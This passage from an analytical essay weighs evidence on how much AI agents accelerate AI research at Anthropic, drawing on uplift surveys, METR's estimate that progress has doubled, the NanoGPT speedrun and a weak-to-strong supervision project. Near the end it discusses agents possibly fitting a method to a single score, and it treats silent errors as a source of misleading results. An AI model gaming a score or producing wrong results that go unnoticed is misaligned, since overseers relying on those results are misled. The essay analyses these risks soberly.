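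Greenblatt's guess was much lower. In the Redwood Research post where he sets out his production function, he put researcher uplift at about 1.55, or about 1.75 for research engineering alone. He had little confidence in these numbers, but thought Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

Part of the disagreement may come from what people compare. Suppose a researcher uses agents to do work in a 40-hour week that would have taken 160 hours by hand. The researcher can truthfully report being four times as fast. But suppose 100 of those 160 hours were for optional extras that nobody would have made by hand. If the extras are worth almost nothing, the week produced about as much value as 60 hours of the old work, and the uplift is about 1.5. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by asking only about the kinds of projects people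 would have worked on anyway, but agents can also add optional tasks within a project.

METR (2026) found a similar gap in a survey that asked about both speed and value. Respondents reported a median speedup of 3 times, but a median increase in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave lower figures than other respondents.

Silent errors don't explain the missing value, because respondents could only allow for errors they had noticed. Someone who believed a false result would have counted it as valuable. Surveys therefore can't measure how much value silent errors remove, and a high self-reported uplift isn't evidence that such errors are rare.

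Reported gains have grown as models improved. Answering the same question for each date, METR's respondents put the value of their work with AI at 1.3 times what it would have been without AI for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. This fits the prediction that gains follow coding ability. But newer models may also make fewer silent errors or catch more of them, and then the silent-error view would predict rising gains too.

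Greenblatt's higher figure for research engineering suggests that agents help most with carrying out experiments. Anthropic likewise reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but remains much weaker at choosing goals. This is weak evidence against the silent-error view, which holds that execution is the main difficulty. However, Anthropic's employees would not have noticed errors that stayed hidden, so they may overestimate how well Claude executes experiments.

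### Whether time has shifted to checking

The closest thing to evidence of such a shift in AI research is the human review bottleneck at Anthropic. Once Claude's code is as good as that of its human engineers, the company expects people to stop writing code and only review it.

The silent-error view predicts this kind of shift, but the bottleneck doesn't show that agents' code is often wrong. People at Anthropic have far more code to review than before, and they could fall behind even if all of it were correct.

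Even a direct measurement of checking time could be misleading, because checking can take up a larger share of the work without the code being any less reliable. Suppose a researcher used to spend five hours writing the code for an experiment and one hour checking it, so checking took 17% of the time. If an agent cuts the writing to half an hour and checking still takes an hour, checking now takes 67% of the time.

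The hours people spend checking each experiment would be more informative. An increase from one hour to three because agents' code needs closer inspection would support the silent-error view. If checking still takes one hour, agents have sped up writing the code without changing how long it takes to check.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Surveys and transcripts measure work rather than results. The broadest evidence on results is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

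The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the lower 1.4 figure. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

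METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they were confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain it, but that they thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. Epoch AI, for example, linked an earlier acceleration in several measures of AI capability to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

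The doubled pace and the 80% share are the basis for the 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, attribute to AI. Assigning AI 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale gives about the same number:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

METR would not be surprised by an overall pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Applying the same calculation to those limits gives 1.2 and 2.4.

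The estimate surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their models had given a speedup of at least 1.7 by November less than a 4% chance. Greenblatt, too, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

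The AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts relied mainly on coding uplift. In the simplest version, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. One forecaster started from an uplift of 2, assumed a doubling time of five months, and thought an uplift of 20 would mean AI could replace a company's programmers. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

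A forecast that started from coding speed was too pessimistic. If much of agents' code gave wrong results, or soon became too messy to build on, the forecast should have been too optimistic. This is evidence against a very large hidden loss from either problem, though the forecasters may have started from too low an estimate of uplift.

A smaller loss could easily go unnoticed. If a company could progress at 2.5 times its old pace but loses a fifth of that progress to silent errors, its measured speedup is 2 times, the same as at a company that could only have reached 2 times and loses nothing. Benchmark scores are also among the easiest results to check, because a mistake that makes a model worse tends to lower its score. METR limits its estimate to well-specified tasks, and silent errors could slow progress more in research that has no such score.

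### How much uplift the doubled pace requires

On Greenblatt's assumptions about compute and training runs, doubling a company's overall progress takes a researcher uplift of about 5.3.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI would have to make researchers around 10 times as fast to double overall progress through better algorithms alone. She reasons that algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, researchers would need to be 4 to 9 times as fast, the square of the speedup in algorithms. She raises this to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labor.

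Anthropic staff now informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models. If Cotra is right, most of that uplift shows up in the company's progress, which leaves little room for unnoticed errors. If Greenblatt's figure of 5.3 is right, less than half does, and staff may be overestimating their speed, doing extra work of little value, or producing wrong results. We can't tell which from the progress figures.

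### Other reasons why results lag behind code

Anthropic's output of merged code has grown eightfold, but no estimate puts the company's progress anywhere near eight times its old pace. Silent errors would produce such a gap, but so would limited research judgment, limited compute and low-value extra code. Comparing different kinds of work could help, because each explanation predicts that agents will help least in a different place:

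| Main limit | Where agents should help least |
| --- | --- |
| Untidy code | Old codebases that many people have to change |
| Silent errors | Experiments whose results nobody can check cheaply |
| Research judgment | Projects in which agents have to choose the question or the approach |
| Computing power | Experiments that need large or long training runs |
| Low-value extra code | Nowhere in particular, but code grows faster than the number of useful experiments |

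Low-value code clearly explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. METR cites an internal Anthropic survey in which staff said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. If the same share of merged code were worthless, the eightfold increase would still be a 5.8-fold one. (The 27% describes work rather than lines of code, and it may have risen since.)

Limited compute can explain why a company's progress rises less than its researchers' speed, but not why researchers who write eight times as much code aren't eight times as productive. Anthropic says its employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company has the capacity to pursue.

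Anthropic tested judgment more directly, using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher investigating an open-ended problem had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

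People had chosen badly at these moments, so they were easier to beat than usual. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Better judgment would save the time and compute that researchers lose on experiments from which they were unlikely to learn much, though it would not fix a wrong dataset or a leaked test set. In the two six-day projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the experts' main objections also concerned judgment rather than code.

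A comment on Kwa's post gives a possible example of limited judgment. The commenter's team can now test more product ideas, and faster, but finds good ones about as often as before. One person's experience with products is weak evidence about research, but it shows how the amount of code could grow without many more useful results, even if every script were correct.

### Agents on tasks with a cheap score

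The best way to tell whether silent errors or poor judgment limits what agents contribute is to look at research where mistakes quickly show up in a score. If agents still contribute little there, silent errors can't be the main reason.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest of this kind, in which contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of quality as fast as they can. In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, METR (2026) uses it to compare agents' contributions with years of human progress on a task that resembles real AI research. If a bug makes the model learn worse, the model takes longer to reach the required quality or never reaches it, so contestants can't easily mistake the bug for an improvement.

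The Decoder reports that since May 2024, people have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps, a 33-fold speedup. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% of speedup. A 33-fold speedup equals about 351 successive improvements of 1%, so on this estimate the whole contest took some 5,600 hours. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that didn't work.

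Agents had made only small contributions. Silent errors are an unlikely reason because checking was easy, and untidy code is also unlikely because contestants are judged only on speed. A shortage of good ideas fits better, especially as people also spent most of their time on failed attempts. METR's study dates from April 2026, so newer models may do better.

The result looks very different from that of Anthropic's own test, in which Claude made training code run 52 times as fast. But Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. By the time agents entered the speedrun, people had already found many of the obvious improvements.

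Public records of discoveries support the same conclusion. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (METR, August 2026) found that the discovery of security vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and that mathematical results had accelerated somewhat, but found no dramatic acceleration in optimizations, such as faster algorithms. People can check a faster algorithm at least as easily as a vulnerability, so ease of checking alone doesn't explain where agents help most. However, AI companies may have made optimizations they haven't disclosed.

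Data on the number and contents of papers doesn't help much to separate the explanations. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found that the number of papers posted online had grown fastest in AI, but that papers in general didn't seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems than before, and counting these doesn't show whether they are correct.

### A result that didn't carry over

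Agents did far better in a project on weak-to-strong supervision, which Anthropic published in April 2026. The question was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The lowest expected score was the weak supervisor's own, and the highest was that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Anthropic measured how much of the difference each method recovered:

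share recovered = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

If the lowest score were 60% and the highest 80%, a method that scored 70% would have recovered half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, equivalent to a score of about 64.6% in this example. Claude agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, equivalent to a score of 79.4%, using about $18,000 of compute.

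People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. This is evidence against the idea that agents can do little research without human judgment. The result is consistent with both views of code quality, because nobody had to maintain the experiment code and the agents could see from the score whether a method worked.

The result then failed to transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This resembles a silent error because the excellent score would have misled a company that relied on it. But the agents' code may have been correct. The method may have worked on small models for reasons that don't apply to large ones, as often happens with methods people develop. Or the agents may have tried so many ideas against one score that they found a method suited to that test, much as the automated systems in Luo and colleagues'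 study favored experiments with lucky test scores.

Checking the code more carefully would help only if it contained a mistake, whereas testing each promising method on a second set of models would reveal a failure to transfer, whatever its cause. To find out whether the agents' errors caused the failure, Anthropic could have people reimplement the winning method from its description and run it on the original models. If this didn't reproduce the 97%, the original result probably came from a mistake in the agents' code. If it did, the method would work as described, but only in that setting.

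A company could do the same on a larger scale with a random sample of finished experiments, half coded by agents and half by people. If independent versions overturned many more of the agents' conclusions than of the people's, that would be evidence for the silent-error view that merged code and self-reported uplift can't provide. To test the short-lived-code view, the company could have some teams clean up their experiment code for a few months and others leave it as it is, then compare how many experiments each team finished.
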